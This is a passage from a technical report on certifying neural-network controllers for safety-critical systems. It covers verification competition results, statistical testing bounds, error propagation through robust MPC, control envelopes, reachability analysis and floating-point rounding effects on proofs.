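The competitions give the best public evidence. Organisers run every tool on hardware of equal cost, and whoever proposes a benchmark sets the time limit for each of its problems. In both of the last two years, the best tools combined bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) had already observed in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. α,β-CROWN won both times. In 2026 it solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94 per cent), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months using an AI coding tool, came second with 3,108.

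Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University entered a deliberately basic tool, SuperSimple, in the 2026 competition. It looks for a counterexample with a standard attack, then tries bound propagation without branching. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85 per cent as many as the winner, but only 544 proofs, 27 per cent as many. It ran without a graphics processor, which may account for part of the difference. Even so, the results suggest that counterexamples are often easy to find where they exist, and that most of the effort goes into proving that a network has none.

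The networks range from a few hundred parameters to 138 million, but the number of parameters is misleading without the size of the region:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Region of inputs in each problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | The whole bounded state space |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Part of the state space |
| Taxiing controller against linear models | 203,000 | 4 | The region of one linear model |
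| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | A whole square |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | Small changes to one image |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | Changes to pixels of one image |

The problems that cover a whole domain have at most six inputs. The image problems have thousands, but each covers only a small region around one image. An error bound over all of X must also cover a whole domain, so the number of inputs usually matters more than the number of parameters. Controllers that copy a small table or a small MPC law are well within the six-input range.

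The taxiing benchmark is the closest to the subject here. It tests whether the output of an aircraft's taxiing controller stays within a stated distance of a linear formula, the same property that the verifier checks in every box of the box algorithm. The controller takes camera images as input, so its developers joined it to a second network that generates the images from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers for the surroundings. That reduces the inputs to four, but a proof then covers only the images that the second network can generate.

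Until recently, such questions were awkward to state in the competition's standard format. The format couldn't express a comparison between an output and a formula in the inputs, so the taxiing team had to add layers that carried the inputs through to the output. A new version, released in 2026, allows properties that involve several networks and nonlinear operations. It should make comparisons between a compressed network and the original easier to state, but not easier to prove.

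The competition's time limits averaged a little over two minutes per problem in 2026. For ACAS Xu the limit was 116 seconds, on problems that originally took from seconds to days, with some never finishing. A certification project could wait far longer, but some problems would probably still go unsolved. In a separate experiment that Ladner and colleagues report, α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 robustness problems on six image classifiers. It ran out of time on 2,994 of them, about 5 per cent. For one of the wider networks the share was 14 per cent, even though the network was trained with a method designed to make certification easier.

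## What can sampled testing show, and where does it fall short?

If a verifier runs out of time, or the network has no reference function, the developer can still test the network on a finite set of inputs. Such tests can support a precise claim about how often the network fails on untested inputs, but not about how badly it fails.

### What n clean tests prove

Suppose a network has probability p of failing on each input it receives in service, where the developer has defined "failing" beforehand. A tester draws n inputs independently, with the same frequencies as in service (the operating distribution), and sees no failures. The chance of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 3/n or more, the chance would be at most e⁻³, or about 5 per cent. Statisticians express this as 95 per cent confidence that p is below 3/n. For 99 per cent confidence, the bound is 4.6/n.

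Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it when nobody in a drug trial has a particular side effect. *Missing data as data* credits the rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

The cooling valve's bad strip is 0.1 °C wide, which is 0.1 per cent of the temperature range. A run of 3,000 clean tests at random temperatures would put p below 0.1 per cent, so a tester who ran that many would probably have found the strip. A strip a hundred times narrower would take 300,000 tests to find as reliably. These figures assume that every temperature is equally likely. If the controller keeps the vessel near the strip, an evenly spread sample would badly understate the risk.

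Whether the samples are independent matters just as much. The reactor controller's 16,000 evaluations showed no excessive errors, but they came from 100 simulated runs, and each state in a run follows from the one before. Only the 100 starting points can count as independent draws, so the test supports the claim that fewer than about 3 per cent of runs contain an excessive error. Treating all 16,000 evaluations as independent would wrongly put the rate of excessive errors below 3/16,000, or about 0.02 per cent.

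### Hoeffding's inequality

The rule of three applies only when there are no failures. Hoeffding's inequality covers the general case. If p̂ is the share of n independent tests that failed, then for any margin t,

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²).

Setting both t and the right-hand side to 0.01 gives a margin of one percentage point at 99 per cent confidence, which requires n ≈ 26,500 tests. A developer who needs only an upper limit on p can drop the factor of 2, which reduces the number to about 23,000. The formula does not depend on the number of inputs to the controller, so the same 23,000 tests would be enough for eight inputs, where the coverage argument needed 6 × 10¹⁵ samples.

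In *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees* (2018), Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues used the inequality to validate a network that copies an MPC law. The network controls a simulated reactor with two states, temperature and concentration, by setting the coolant flow between 0 and 2. They designed the MPC law to tolerate command errors of up to 0.0051, then trained the network on 1.6 million examples.

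They avoided the independence problem by counting a whole run as one test. Each run began at a random state and continued until the reactor was close enough to its target to switch to a simple controller that had its own guarantee. The run passed if the network's error stayed within 0.0051 at every step. Of 34,980 runs, 99.87 per cent passed. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.87 percentage points for that many runs, so they concluded with 99 per cent confidence that at least 99 per cent of random starts lead to a stable run within the reactor's limits. The procedure, including generating the training data, took about 500 hours on a quad-core PC.

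Unlike a worst-case error bound, this guarantee allows some failures. About 45 runs failed, so 0.0051 is not a valid ε for this network, and a verifier would have rejected it. The statistical method accepts the network because failures are rare. That may be reasonable, since exceeding the tolerance does not necessarily make the reactor unsafe. The 1 per cent limit is also cautious, because Hoeffding's inequality does not take into account how rare the failures were. A calculation that did would put the limit near 0.2 per cent.

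The procedure also lets the developer add runs whenever the network has not yet passed, but Hoeffding's inequality holds only for a number of runs chosen in advance. Each extra look at the results is another chance to pass by luck, so ten looks at 99 per cent confidence each guarantee only 90 per cent confidence overall. The developer can correct for this by requiring higher confidence at each look, which takes few extra runs.

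Other control engineers have adopted the method. *Safe and Fast Tracking on a Robot Manipulator* (2019) applies it to a robot arm, on the grounds that it is difficult to guarantee an error limit for every input with deep networks. The review *Neural Networks for Fast Optimisation in Model Predictive Control* (2023) describes several later examples.

### One failure in a billion hours

DAL A is linked to a rate of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate takes 3 × 10⁹ flight hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reports that IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, has the same figure for its highest integrity level.

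Testing many copies at once still takes too long when the failure rate is very low. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with one chance in a billion of failing during a ten-hour mission. A single copy would run for 1.14 million years on average before its first failure, and with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take 114 years on average.

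Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar result from a different starting point in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They showed that after t failure-free hours, an observer with no prior opinion should believe there is an even chance that the next failure comes within another t hours. An observer who wants even odds of a billion failure-free hours must therefore first watch a billion. Littlewood and Strigini also calculated that, at a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. That implies about 100 million flight hours over the fleet's life, a thirtieth of what the rule of three requires.

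Daniels and Tudor point out that any change to the software restarts the count of test hours. Retraining changes nearly every weight in a network, so none of the earlier hours would carry over.

A small network with a fast reference function is a partial exception. Comparing the tailplane network with its table is much faster than flying, whereas Butler and Finelli expected tests to run no faster than real operation, partly because the tester must also work out the right answer. If the network runs ten times a second, a failure probability of 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ per input is low enough to meet the hourly target. By the rule of three, showing this requires about 10¹⁴ inputs with no failures. At 20 million comparisons a second, one processor thread would finish in about two months.

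The developer would then have to draw airspeeds, altitudes and weights with the frequencies found in operation, including combinations that occur once in many millions of flights, and nobody has data on those. Looking back on their earlier paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) made the related point that cheap computing allows far more tests, but confidence then depends on whether the test equipment can be trusted, including to judge which answers are right. For the tailplane network, proving a bound over the table's 8,000 cells would take less work and would not require knowing the operating frequencies.

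DO-178C does not require a failure rate for software. It states that developing software to a particular level does not imply a failure rate, and that safety engineers cannot use these levels the way they use hardware failure rates. Daniels and Tudor support this position, arguing that the usual statistics rest on assumptions that do not hold for software. A program with a 16-bit counter might work 65,535 times and fail the next time. One that mishandles 29 February could have run cleanly for 35,040 hours from 1 March 2016, then failed on 29 February 2020.

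The example of the counter applies only weakly to a network that maps inputs to outputs, because the network keeps no memory between calls, although the code around it might. The leap-day example applies fully. If engineers test a braking network from April to October, the tests will include very little ice, however many hours they run.

In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini distinguished evidence that software fails at less than a certain rate from evidence that it has no faults, though they still prefer to express doubt as a probability. They placed good development practice in the second category. A proved error bound belongs there too. If the proof is right, errors above ε never occur in X, so nobody has to demonstrate a rate of 10⁻⁹ for them.

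### A low average error and 1,955 counterexamples

Mathiesen and colleagues compared a conventional validation score with the result of a search over the whole domain. Their network predicts a sequence of 50 future states of a simple nonlinear system. It uses Koopman theory, which represents a nonlinear system as a linear one in a larger space. One part of the network lifts the starting state into that space, repeated multiplication by a matrix moves it forward in time, and another part converts each result back.

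On validation data, the mean squared error was 0.002. That corresponds to a typical error of about 0.045, less than half the tolerance of 0.1. The box algorithm then searched the whole domain in 64 minutes. It found 1,955 counterexamples with errors above 0.1 and certified 97.20 per cent of the domain. (Another version of the paper gives 99.03 per cent.)

The count of 1,955 counterexamples is of limited use because it depends on how finely the program cut the boxes, and many of them may belong to the same bad region. The network fails on at most the uncertified 2.8 per cent of the domain, and possibly less, since a single bad point disqualifies a whole box.

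The experiment is stronger evidence against relying on average errors than against sampling. The mean squared error can be 0.002 even when a fifth of all predicted values are wrong by just over 0.1, because 0.2 × 0.1² = 0.002. A tester who had recorded the largest error instead of the mean might easily have noticed the problem. If the network failed on even 1 per cent of the domain, 300 random tests would have had a 95 per cent chance of finding a failure. However, the list of certified boxes shows where the network is reliable, which those tests could not have done.

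### What testing does better

Testing requires only a way to judge each output, not a formula for the reference function or a Lipschitz constant. For a camera network, the judge can be a person who labels the images. A buyer can also test a supplier's network without access to its weights.

A test can also run the real binary on the real processor, with its rounding, memory limits and sensor interfaces. If a programmer had swapped the altitude and airspeed inputs, the first few tests would probably reveal the mistake. A proof about the network's weights would miss it, because the proof would still be correct.

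The most important advantage of testing is that it can expose a wrong specification. If the reference controller for a braking network assumes a dry road, a test on a wet track would reveal the mistake, but no comparison of the network with the reference could.

The best tests for finding faults usually use chosen inputs rather than random ones. Daniels and Tudor note that software errors cluster at limits and boundaries, so testers try values there. A clean result from such tests is reassuring, but the rule of three does not apply, because the tester did not draw the inputs from the operating distribution. Most tests that DO-178C and ISO 26262 call for are of this kind, and they yield no failure probability.

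### Guarantees from data the developer has already used

The statistical guarantees described so far assume that the test inputs did not influence the network. Training data violates this assumption because training adjusts the weights to do well on that data. Generalisation bounds, a central topic of learning theory and the subject of an objective in EASA's guidance, are an attempt to derive a guarantee from training data despite this.

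The simplest such bound allows for every network that training could have produced. If there are M possible networks, the chance that any of them has a true failure rate more than t above its observed rate is at most M times Hoeffding's limit for one:

M exp(−2nt²).

A network with 9,000 weights of 32 bits each has M = 2²⁸⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible settings. Covering all of them raises the number of examples needed, n, from 23,000 to about a billion for a margin of one percentage point at 99 per cent confidence. Theorists have found sharper bounds that use other measures of a network's complexity, but setting aside 23,000 fresh examples is usually easier. Either method bounds only an average or a failure rate under one distribution, so the error on rare inputs can still be very large.

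The same reasoning is much more useful when the developer makes only one small choice after seeing the data. *Over-estimation guarantees for Surrogate Neural Networks for Braking Distance Estimation* (Ducoffe, 2022) describes an example from Airbus, in which a network replaces a heavy physics model that predicts how much runway an aircraft needs to stop. Overestimating the distance is inconvenient but underestimating it is dangerous, so Airbus wanted the network to predict a longer distance than the physics model does.

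Ordinary training gave good accuracy, but the network under-estimated the distance 55 per cent of the time. The team added a constant to every prediction, just large enough to remove all under-estimates from 181,000 calibration samples. Because those samples determined the constant, the team could not treat them as a fresh test, so it proved a bound that holds for every possible constant at once.

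The probability of an under-estimate is at most 4 × 10⁻⁴, or one prediction in 2,500, with 99.9999999% confidence. The team used Bernstein's inequality, which gives a tighter bound when failures are rare. Hoeffding's inequality would have given a weaker bound of about one in 130, even for a constant chosen beforehand. On a separate test set, the observed rate was no more than one in 100,000.

The added constant made the network less accurate. Even with a training method designed to keep the constant small, the mean squared error rose from about 5 to 94, which roughly quadruples the typical error. With two other training methods, the mean squared error was 112 and 142.

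One in 2,500 is also a weak guarantee for a warning system on an airliner, and its meaning depends on how the team drew the samples. Ducoffe notes that authorities require the developer to cover a wider domain than the aircraft will use. If the developer samples this wider domain evenly and the extra inputs are easy, the failure probability falls even though the network is no better where the aircraft flies.

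Airbus researchers tried formal proof on the same task. They relied on braking distance never falling as speed rises, which makes the reference value at a box's highest speed an upper limit for the whole box, so they needed no Lipschitz constant. A network they trained to stay above these limits everywhere had a typical error of 445.7, against 3.3 for a network without the guarantee. A one-sided guarantee can therefore make a network much less accurate, although finer boxes would presumably narrow the gap.

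### A proposal for statistical certification

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, want regulators to accept sampling as the main evidence. An authority would first set an acceptable failure probability and the range of disturbances the system must withstand. The developer would then sample the network to show that it meets the limit. Neither step requires access to the weights, and anyone can repeat the test after an update.

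Fixing the limit first is a real strength, as it was for the braking tolerance. The scheme would also work for camera networks.

The statistics are less convincing. For each image, a tool called RoMA adds random disturbances and records the network's highest score for a wrong answer. If these scores fit a normal distribution, perhaps after a transformation, RoMA uses the curve to calculate how often the network would give a wrong answer. A second tool, gRoMA, averages the results over many images and adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality. In a comparison on small collision-avoidance networks, RoMA's estimates were within 1 per cent of the exact probabilities and took under 16 minutes, while exact counting took hours.

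Agreement to within 1 per cent is no evidence about probabilities near 10⁻⁹, the limit in Levy and Perl's example of a camera-based emergency brake. A normal curve reaches that probability six standard deviations from its mean, where a sample of ordinary size has no points to check the curve against. Hoeffding's inequality requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images for a margin of 10⁻⁹ at 99 per cent confidence.

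The method also starts from images that the network already classifies correctly, so a pedestrian it misses in a clear picture would not count as a failure. The limit is per hour of driving, while the tools estimate a probability per disturbed image. The emergency brake example is a worked illustration with no measurements. The scheme could be useful where a failure rate of one in a thousand is acceptable, but it does not overcome the obstacle that Butler and Finelli described.

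### What each kind of evidence can establish

Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993 that a proof may contain an error, and that finding it would not reveal how often the system fails, which could be very rarely or very often. Statistical evidence does not have this weakness. In 2011 they complained that nobody collects figures on how often "proved" properties turn out to be false. The possibility of a faulty proof is another reason to keep some tests after a proof, because a single test error above ε would show that something in the proof, the tool or the code is wrong.

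| Evidence | Can establish | Cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Average error on test data | How well the network fits typical inputs | The largest error, or where it occurs |
| n clean random tests | A failure probability below 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence | That no failures exist, or the rate under different operating conditions |
| Random tests with some failures | A failure rate close to the observed one | How large an error could be on an untested input |
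| Generalisation bound | A limit on the failure rate from data that influenced the network | A useful limit for most networks without enormous amounts of data |
| Chosen tests on real hardware | Faults in the code, the interfaces or the specification | A failure probability |
| Proved worst-case error bound | An error of at most ε at every input in X, however rare | That the reference is right, or how often inputs fall outside X |

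Engineers can also combine proof with probability. In *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021) divided the possible states of an aircraft encounter into cells and used a verifier to find every advisory a collision-avoidance network could give in each cell. They then used a probabilistic model of how aircraft respond to advisories, assuming the most dangerous advisory possible in each cell, to calculate an upper limit on the probability of reaching an unsafe state. This limit depends on the aircraft model being right, but it accounts for every input to the network, including rare ones.

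## What does a small controller error prove about the whole system?

A proof that the drone network's thrust is always within 3 newtons of the MPC law's does not show that the drone will stay below its altitude limit. An error can occur at every step, and each step starts from a state that earlier errors have shifted. To use ε in a safety argument, an engineer must bound how much these shifts can accumulate and show that the controller's design leaves enough margin for them.

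### From a command error to a disturbed state

F(x, u) is the state one step after x if the controller commands u. When the reference controller commands u, the network commands u + e, where the error e has size at most ε, so the system moves to F(x, u + e) instead of F(x, u). If a change in the command changes the next state by at most L_u times as much, the two states are at most L_u ε apart. The network therefore has the same effect as the reference controller plus an outside disturbance, such as wind, that shifts the state by at most L_u ε per step. Engineers already know how to design controllers that withstand disturbances up to a given size, and Alsmeier and colleagues use one of these designs.

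The simulated drone has a mass of 1 kilogram and takes a new command every 0.05 seconds, so L_u is 0.05. An error of 3 newtons changes its velocity by at most 0.15 m/s per step.

Now suppose that the drone follows a plan without correcting its course, and let d_n be its distance from the planned state after n steps. At each step the dynamics stretch the existing distance by a factor of at most L_x, and the new error adds at most L_u ε:

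d_{n+1} ≤ L_x d_n + L_u ε.

Starting from d_0 = 0 and applying this n times gives a geometric series:

d_n ≤ L_u ε (1 + L_x + … + L_x^{n−1}) = L_u ε (L_x^n − 1)/(L_x − 1).

If L_x is below 1, the deviation never exceeds L_u ε/(1 − L_x), however long the plan. If L_x is exactly 1, the bound after n steps is n L_u ε. If L_x is above 1, the bound grows exponentially with n.

### Leaving room for the error

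Robust MPC uses this formula to tighten its limits. If the drone could be r metres higher than planned at some future step, the plan for that step must stay at least r metres below the ceiling. The planned thrust must also stay between −27 and 27 newtons, so that an error of 3 newtons cannot take it past the real limit of 30.

The drone's L_x is 1.05, and the design allows for a further random disturbance of 0.001 per step, which makes 0.151 in total. Altitude may range from −20 to 40 metres and velocity from −25 to 25 m/s. Each range loses the possible deviation at both ends:

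| Steps ahead | Largest deviation | Altitude range lost | Velocity range lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 1.90 | 6.3% | 7.6% |
| 20 | 4.99 | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 29 | 9.41 | 31.4% | 37.6% |

The horizon is 30 steps, so step 29 is the last one with tightened limits, and it is only 1.45 seconds ahead. Alsmeier and colleagues chose this horizon to balance looking further ahead against losing more of the range. They could not have extended it much, because by step 37 the tightened ceiling would be 24.7 metres, below the 25 metres at which the drone is supposed to hover.

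The formula also overestimates the effect of the error. A constant error of 3 newtons would change the drone's velocity by about 4.4 m/s and its altitude by about 3 metres in 1.45 seconds, and drag would reduce both changes. The formula gives bounds of 9.4 m/s and 9.4 metres because it applies the same stretching factor in every direction. A calculation specific to the drone would remove less than half as much from either range.

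Feedback can reduce the loss further. In tube MPC, a second, simple controller steers the system back towards the plan whenever it drifts. If these corrections shrank every deviation by 10 per cent per step, the total would never exceed 0.151/0.1 = 1.51. But the second controller needs part of the command range for its corrections. Adding one also doesn't guarantee that deviations shrink, as Alsmeier and colleagues point out, so the shrinkage needs a separate proof.

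With the tightened limits, safety can be proved by induction. In any state where the robust MPC can find a plan, the network's error is at most ε. The tightening ensures that a plan also exists in the next state, so the error bound holds there too. In the model, the system therefore stays within its limits indefinitely and never leaves the region where the bound holds. It also settles near its target, though a larger disturbance may keep it further away.

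The induction also requires every plan to end in a terminal region, where a simple backup controller is known to work. A disturbance at the first step can shift the end of the plan by up to L_x^{N−1} L_u ε, where N here is the number of steps in the horizon, so there must be that much room around the region. For the drone, L_x²⁹ is about 4.1.

The engineer has to choose ε before training because the network copies the tightened MPC law, which depends on ε. If the trained network misses its target, moving to a larger ε changes the law, and the engineer must compute the training data again. Choosing a generous ε at the start avoids this but reduces the operating range. For the reactor, with an ε of 0.05, the same formula removes about 25 per cent of each concentration's range at the last step. An ε of 0.005 would remove only 9 per cent, but proving it by the coverage argument would need far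 more samples. The reactor's L_x of 1.11 and L_u of 0.05 are also numerical estimates, so its safety argument has the same weakness as its error bound.

### A threshold for stability

Fabiani and Goulart derive a limit on ε for linear systems that the MPC law already stabilizes. They track V, the cost of the best plan from the current state, which is zero at the target and rises with distance from it. Under the reference controller, V falls at each step to at most a fraction γ of its previous value. The network's error can add at most Kε to that, where K depends on how strongly a command moves the state and how steeply V changes.

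Let c be the highest level of V at which every state still respects the limits. Their condition is

ε < ζ = (ρ − γ)c / K.

The designer chooses ρ between γ and 1. A value near 1 tolerates larger errors but guarantees only slower progress towards the target. Fabiani and Goulart set ρ to 0.9999, and all six of their mass-and-spring networks passed, including the one with a worst-case error of 0.283 and a ζ of 1.

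Passing guarantees only that V will fall to about (ε/ζ)c, which is 28 per cent of c for that network. Since V grows roughly with the square of the distance, the masses could remain about half as far from the target as the edge of the safe region. At ten steps a second, a ρ of 0.9999 guarantees only that V halves every 11 or 12 minutes until it reaches that level. In simulation, the networks did far better, following almost the same trajectories as the MPC law.

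To prove that the system reaches the target exactly, Fabiani and Goulart need two more conditions. The error must be zero at the target, since otherwise the network would keep pushing the system away. The error must also change slowly near the target, with a Lipschitz constant below a second threshold. Four of the six networks met that threshold. The other two had constants of 1.49 and 0.8, against limits of 0.14 and 0.1, yet they also performed well in simulation.

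If a network exceeds either threshold, this method therefore cannot prove the system stable, but the system may still be stable. The proof assumes that the largest error occurs in the worst place and pushes in the worst direction at every step. A real error may be large only in states the system soon leaves, or may even push it towards the target. Even a network that passes may lack a strict proof, because Fabiani and Goulart estimated several of the quantities used to calculate ζ numerically.

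### Safety without closeness to a reference

A network can also be safe without resembling any reference. If the braking network from the ISO 26262 example braked 1 m/s² harder than its reference, it would violate its 0.2 m/s² requirement but still stop short of the queue.

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, compare the network with a control envelope, a rule that permits a range of commands in each state. Their method, VerSAILLE, has four steps:

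1. An engineer describes the physics and the envelope in differential dynamic logic, a formal language for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion.
2. The engineer uses a theorem prover to show that any controller that obeys the envelope is safe for an unlimited time. This takes an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and stays true after every step.
3. A program turns the envelope into a formula that relates each input to the permitted outputs.
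4. A network verifier checks that the network satisfies the formula at every input where the invariant holds.

In their main example, a car follows another that drives at constant speed. If the gap is p, the closing speed is v and the strongest braking is B, the invariant requires p ≥ v²/(2B), which is again the stopping distance formula. The envelope always permits full braking, and it permits other accelerations only if full braking from the next decision onward will still be enough to avoid a collision.

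The networks were trained by reinforcement learning and had no reference function. The verifier found that the larger network produced unsafe accelerations for about 3 per cent of inputs, some of which led to crashes in simulation. After two more rounds of training concentrated on those inputs, it was safe everywhere except at very small gaps, where Teuber and colleagues suggest an emergency-braking backup. Each verification run took at most two and a half minutes.

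An envelope can be safe in theory but useless with real hardware. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025), in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, give the example of a robot that can only move towards a wall. It is safe if it always picks a speed that keeps it from reaching the wall before its next decision. But if the motor can add even a tiny error, the robot will hit the wall once it is close enough, and stopping earlier only postpones this. Letting the robot reverse solves the problem.

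They model such errors as a game in which a "good Demon" picks a command and a "bad Angel" then picks the worst permitted error. An envelope is robust if the Demon can always keep the system safe. The cruise-control envelope failed this test because it relied on the car braking at exactly B. They revised the envelope and proved the network safe for errors of up to 1.0 in its commanded acceleration. Verification took 9.3 minutes instead of 2. They also proved that two networks for vertical collision avoidance are safe under small errors. The 2024 paper had already proved these two safe without errors, for intruders in level flight, but had found unsafe advice from six related networks.

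This work also offers a way to combine an envelope with an error bound. Teuber and colleagues allowed the robot to reverse and proved that a simple speed formula keeps it safe even if the speed is off by up to 0.25. Any network proved to be within 0.25 of the formula is therefore safe too, without a separate check against the envelope.

### Following every reachable state

Reachability analysis needs neither a reference nor an envelope. Clavière and colleagues divide the possible starting states of an aircraft encounter into boxes and follow each box for up to 20 seconds. For each one-second period, a simulation with guaranteed error limits encloses all the positions the aircraft could pass through, including those between decisions. Bound propagation then finds every advisory the network could give from the box. If the network could give two, the program follows both. The proof succeeds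 if no box ever includes a collision.

The boxes always contain every reachable state, but they also contain states the aircraft cannot reach. These extra states can accumulate from step to step, so a false alarm becomes more likely as the analysis covers more steps. Smaller starting boxes help but take more computing time.

*Sample-Free Safety Assessment of Neural Network Controllers via Taylor Methods* (Evans and Armellin, 2026) uses polynomials instead of boxes to follow a simulated spacecraft approaching a target. The network chooses the direction of thrust. A polynomial in the starting position approximates how close the spacecraft comes to the target's position and velocity, and interval arithmetic bounds the polynomial's values. Where the approximation is poor, the program splits the region of starting positions in two. It produced 35 pieces and assessed 30 of them, covering 92.2 per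 cent of the region, as safe. The other five were at the edges.

These results are not a proof, because Evans and Armellin only estimate the part of the motion that the polynomial leaves out. They fit a curve to the sizes of the polynomial's known terms and extend it by one term. The true remainder could be larger than this estimate, so the method is not sound in the sense DO-333 requires. It is still useful for finding weak regions that random simulation might miss.

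### Choosing between the routes

An error bound is the best choice when the reference controller already has a safety proof with margin for error. The developer then has to prove only the bound, and the network inherits the reference's safety, stability and operating limits. If the reference has no such proof, a small ε shows only that the network is about as safe as a controller whose safety nobody has established.

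An envelope is stronger when the network has no reference or should improve on the one it has. It also gives a guarantee with no time limit. But somebody must find an envelope and an invariant simple enough for a theorem prover, and the result covers only the property in the proof, so a cruise controller that brakes constantly could pass.

Reachability analysis requires less manual proof and can handle controllers that switch between several networks. It suits short events with a clear end, such as an aircraft encounter, better than a reactor that runs for months. Teuber and colleagues tried four reachability tools on their cruise-control problem. Only one produced a proof, which covered 0.1 seconds of driving from 0.009 per cent of the states. Their own verifier covered all the states for unlimited time in 70 seconds, not counting the human effort of proving the envelope.

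### What else uses up the tolerance

All three routes prove safety in a model, and the approximation error is only one of several differences between the model and the real system. In robust MPC, every difference has to fit within the disturbance the design allows.

**Model mismatch.** The drone's design allows 0.001 per step for everything except the network's error. If the drone were 1 per cent heavier than the model, its velocity at hovering thrust would be off by about 0.005 m/s per step, five times the allowance. This velocity error would also be in the same direction at every step, whereas the theorem of Alsmeier and colleagues assumes independent random disturbances. In their simulations the network's error never exceeded 1.35 newtons, so the unused tolerance could probably have absorbed the extra weight, but the proof does not establish this.

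If a sensor reading is off by σ, the reference's command can be wrong by up to L_f σ, so the total command error can reach ε + L_f σ. With the drone's estimated L_f of about 20, a velocity error of 0.1 m/s could change the thrust by 2 newtons. A design that tolerates 3 newtons would need a network with an ε of at most 1 newton.

**Delay.** The drone model applies each command immediately. At 25 m/s the drone moves 1.25 metres in one step, so a command that arrives one step late could be wrong by as much as 25 newtons. A designer can include a known delay in the model, as Clavière and colleagues do by having each command take effect one period after the measurement. Replacing the MPC solver with the network may also reduce delay. The solver took up to 214 milliseconds on a laptop, over four times the drone's 50-millisecond step, while the network never took more than 2 milliseconds.

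### Controllers that choose between actions

Some controllers choose from a short list of actions instead of setting a continuous command. The ACAS Xu networks, for example, score five advisories, and the aircraft follows the one with the lowest score. A proved bound on the error in these scores does not bound the error in the aircraft's turn.

Suppose the table scores a strong left turn at 10.0 and a strong right turn at 10.1, and the network's scores are within 0.1 of the table's. The network might score them 10.1 and 10.0, changing the turn rate from 3 degrees per second left to 3 degrees per second right. The network is guaranteed to choose the same action as the table only where the table's best score differs from its second-best by more than 2ε. Elsewhere, the command can change by as much as the difference between any two actions, so L_u ε does not bound the disturbance.

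A smaller ε shrinks the region where this can happen but cannot eliminate it, because the table's preferred advisory has to change somewhere. Teuber and colleagues therefore check whether the network is still safe wherever an error could change its choice. They trained a cruise controller that can only brake, hold its speed or accelerate, and proved it safe for errors of up to 0.01. For networks like these, a useful requirement would list the acceptable actions for each input and allow more than one near the boundaries between actions.

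## Does the bound still hold in the installed system?

The proof of the tailplane network's 0.1-degree bound applies to a formula evaluated with exact numbers. The aircraft runs a binary file on a processor that rounds, with inputs from real sensors. Each step from the formula to the installed system can introduce an error.

### Rounding

A standard 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, so each addition or multiplication can introduce a relative error of up to 2⁻²⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸. That is enough to violate a property that a verifier proved by a very small margin.

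In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) tried to break such proofs. They used MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on mixed-integer programming, on two image classifiers. They dimmed each image until the verifier could only just prove that no small change to the pixels would alter the classification. Then they took the permitted change that came closest to altering it and adjusted the pixels at random, by up to 2 parts in 10 million, until rounding error changed the classification. This worked in 82 of 320 cases across five standard ways of running the networks, which are mathematically equivalent but round differently. Winograd, a fast graphics-processor method, accounted for 32 of the 82.

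An error bound has the same weakness if the true maximum error is 0.0999999 degrees and the limit is 0.1. The remedy is to calculate how far rounding can move the output. Write N̂ for the network as the processor computes it, and ρ for a proved limit on the difference between N̂ and N anywhere in X. Then

‖f(x) − N̂(x)‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − N(x)‖ + ‖N(x) − N̂(x)‖ ≤ ε + ρ.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, derives such a limit layer by layer. Each layer stretches the rounding error it receives and adds some of its own. Leaving out the added constants and some minute terms, the error D after a layer is at most

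D_new = (s + κt) D_old + κtr.

Here s is the norm of the layer's weight matrix, t is the norm of that matrix with each weight replaced by its absolute value, and r is the largest possible size of the layer's exact input. If each neuron adds up n products, κ is about (n + 1) times the relative error of one operation.

Suppose the tailplane network has three layers with n = 50, s = 2 and t = 5, and its scaled input has size at most 1. Then κ is about 3 × 10⁻⁶, and r is 1, 2 and 4 for the three layers. The limit on the rounding error grows from 0.000015 to 0.000061 to 0.00018 degrees, so proving ε = 0.0998 would be enough to meet the 0.1-degree requirement. In 16-bit arithmetic, where each operation can be 8,192 times less accurate, the same calculation gives ρ ≈ 1.6 degrees. The proof would then fail because this limit exceeds the requirement, even though the real rounding error would probably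 be much smaller.

The formula holds whatever order the processor adds the products in, so it still applies when compilers change the order, as they often do. It does not cover Winograd convolution, which performs different operations. It also fails if a number grows too large for the format, so Murray's program first checks that none can.

ReLUs cause no rounding, but some other nonlinear steps do. In exact arithmetic, the SoftSign function, x/(1 + |x|), never falls as x rises, but rounding can make it fall. In a 32-bit example from *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025), raising x from 15 to about 15.000003 lowers the output from 0.9375 to 0.93749994.

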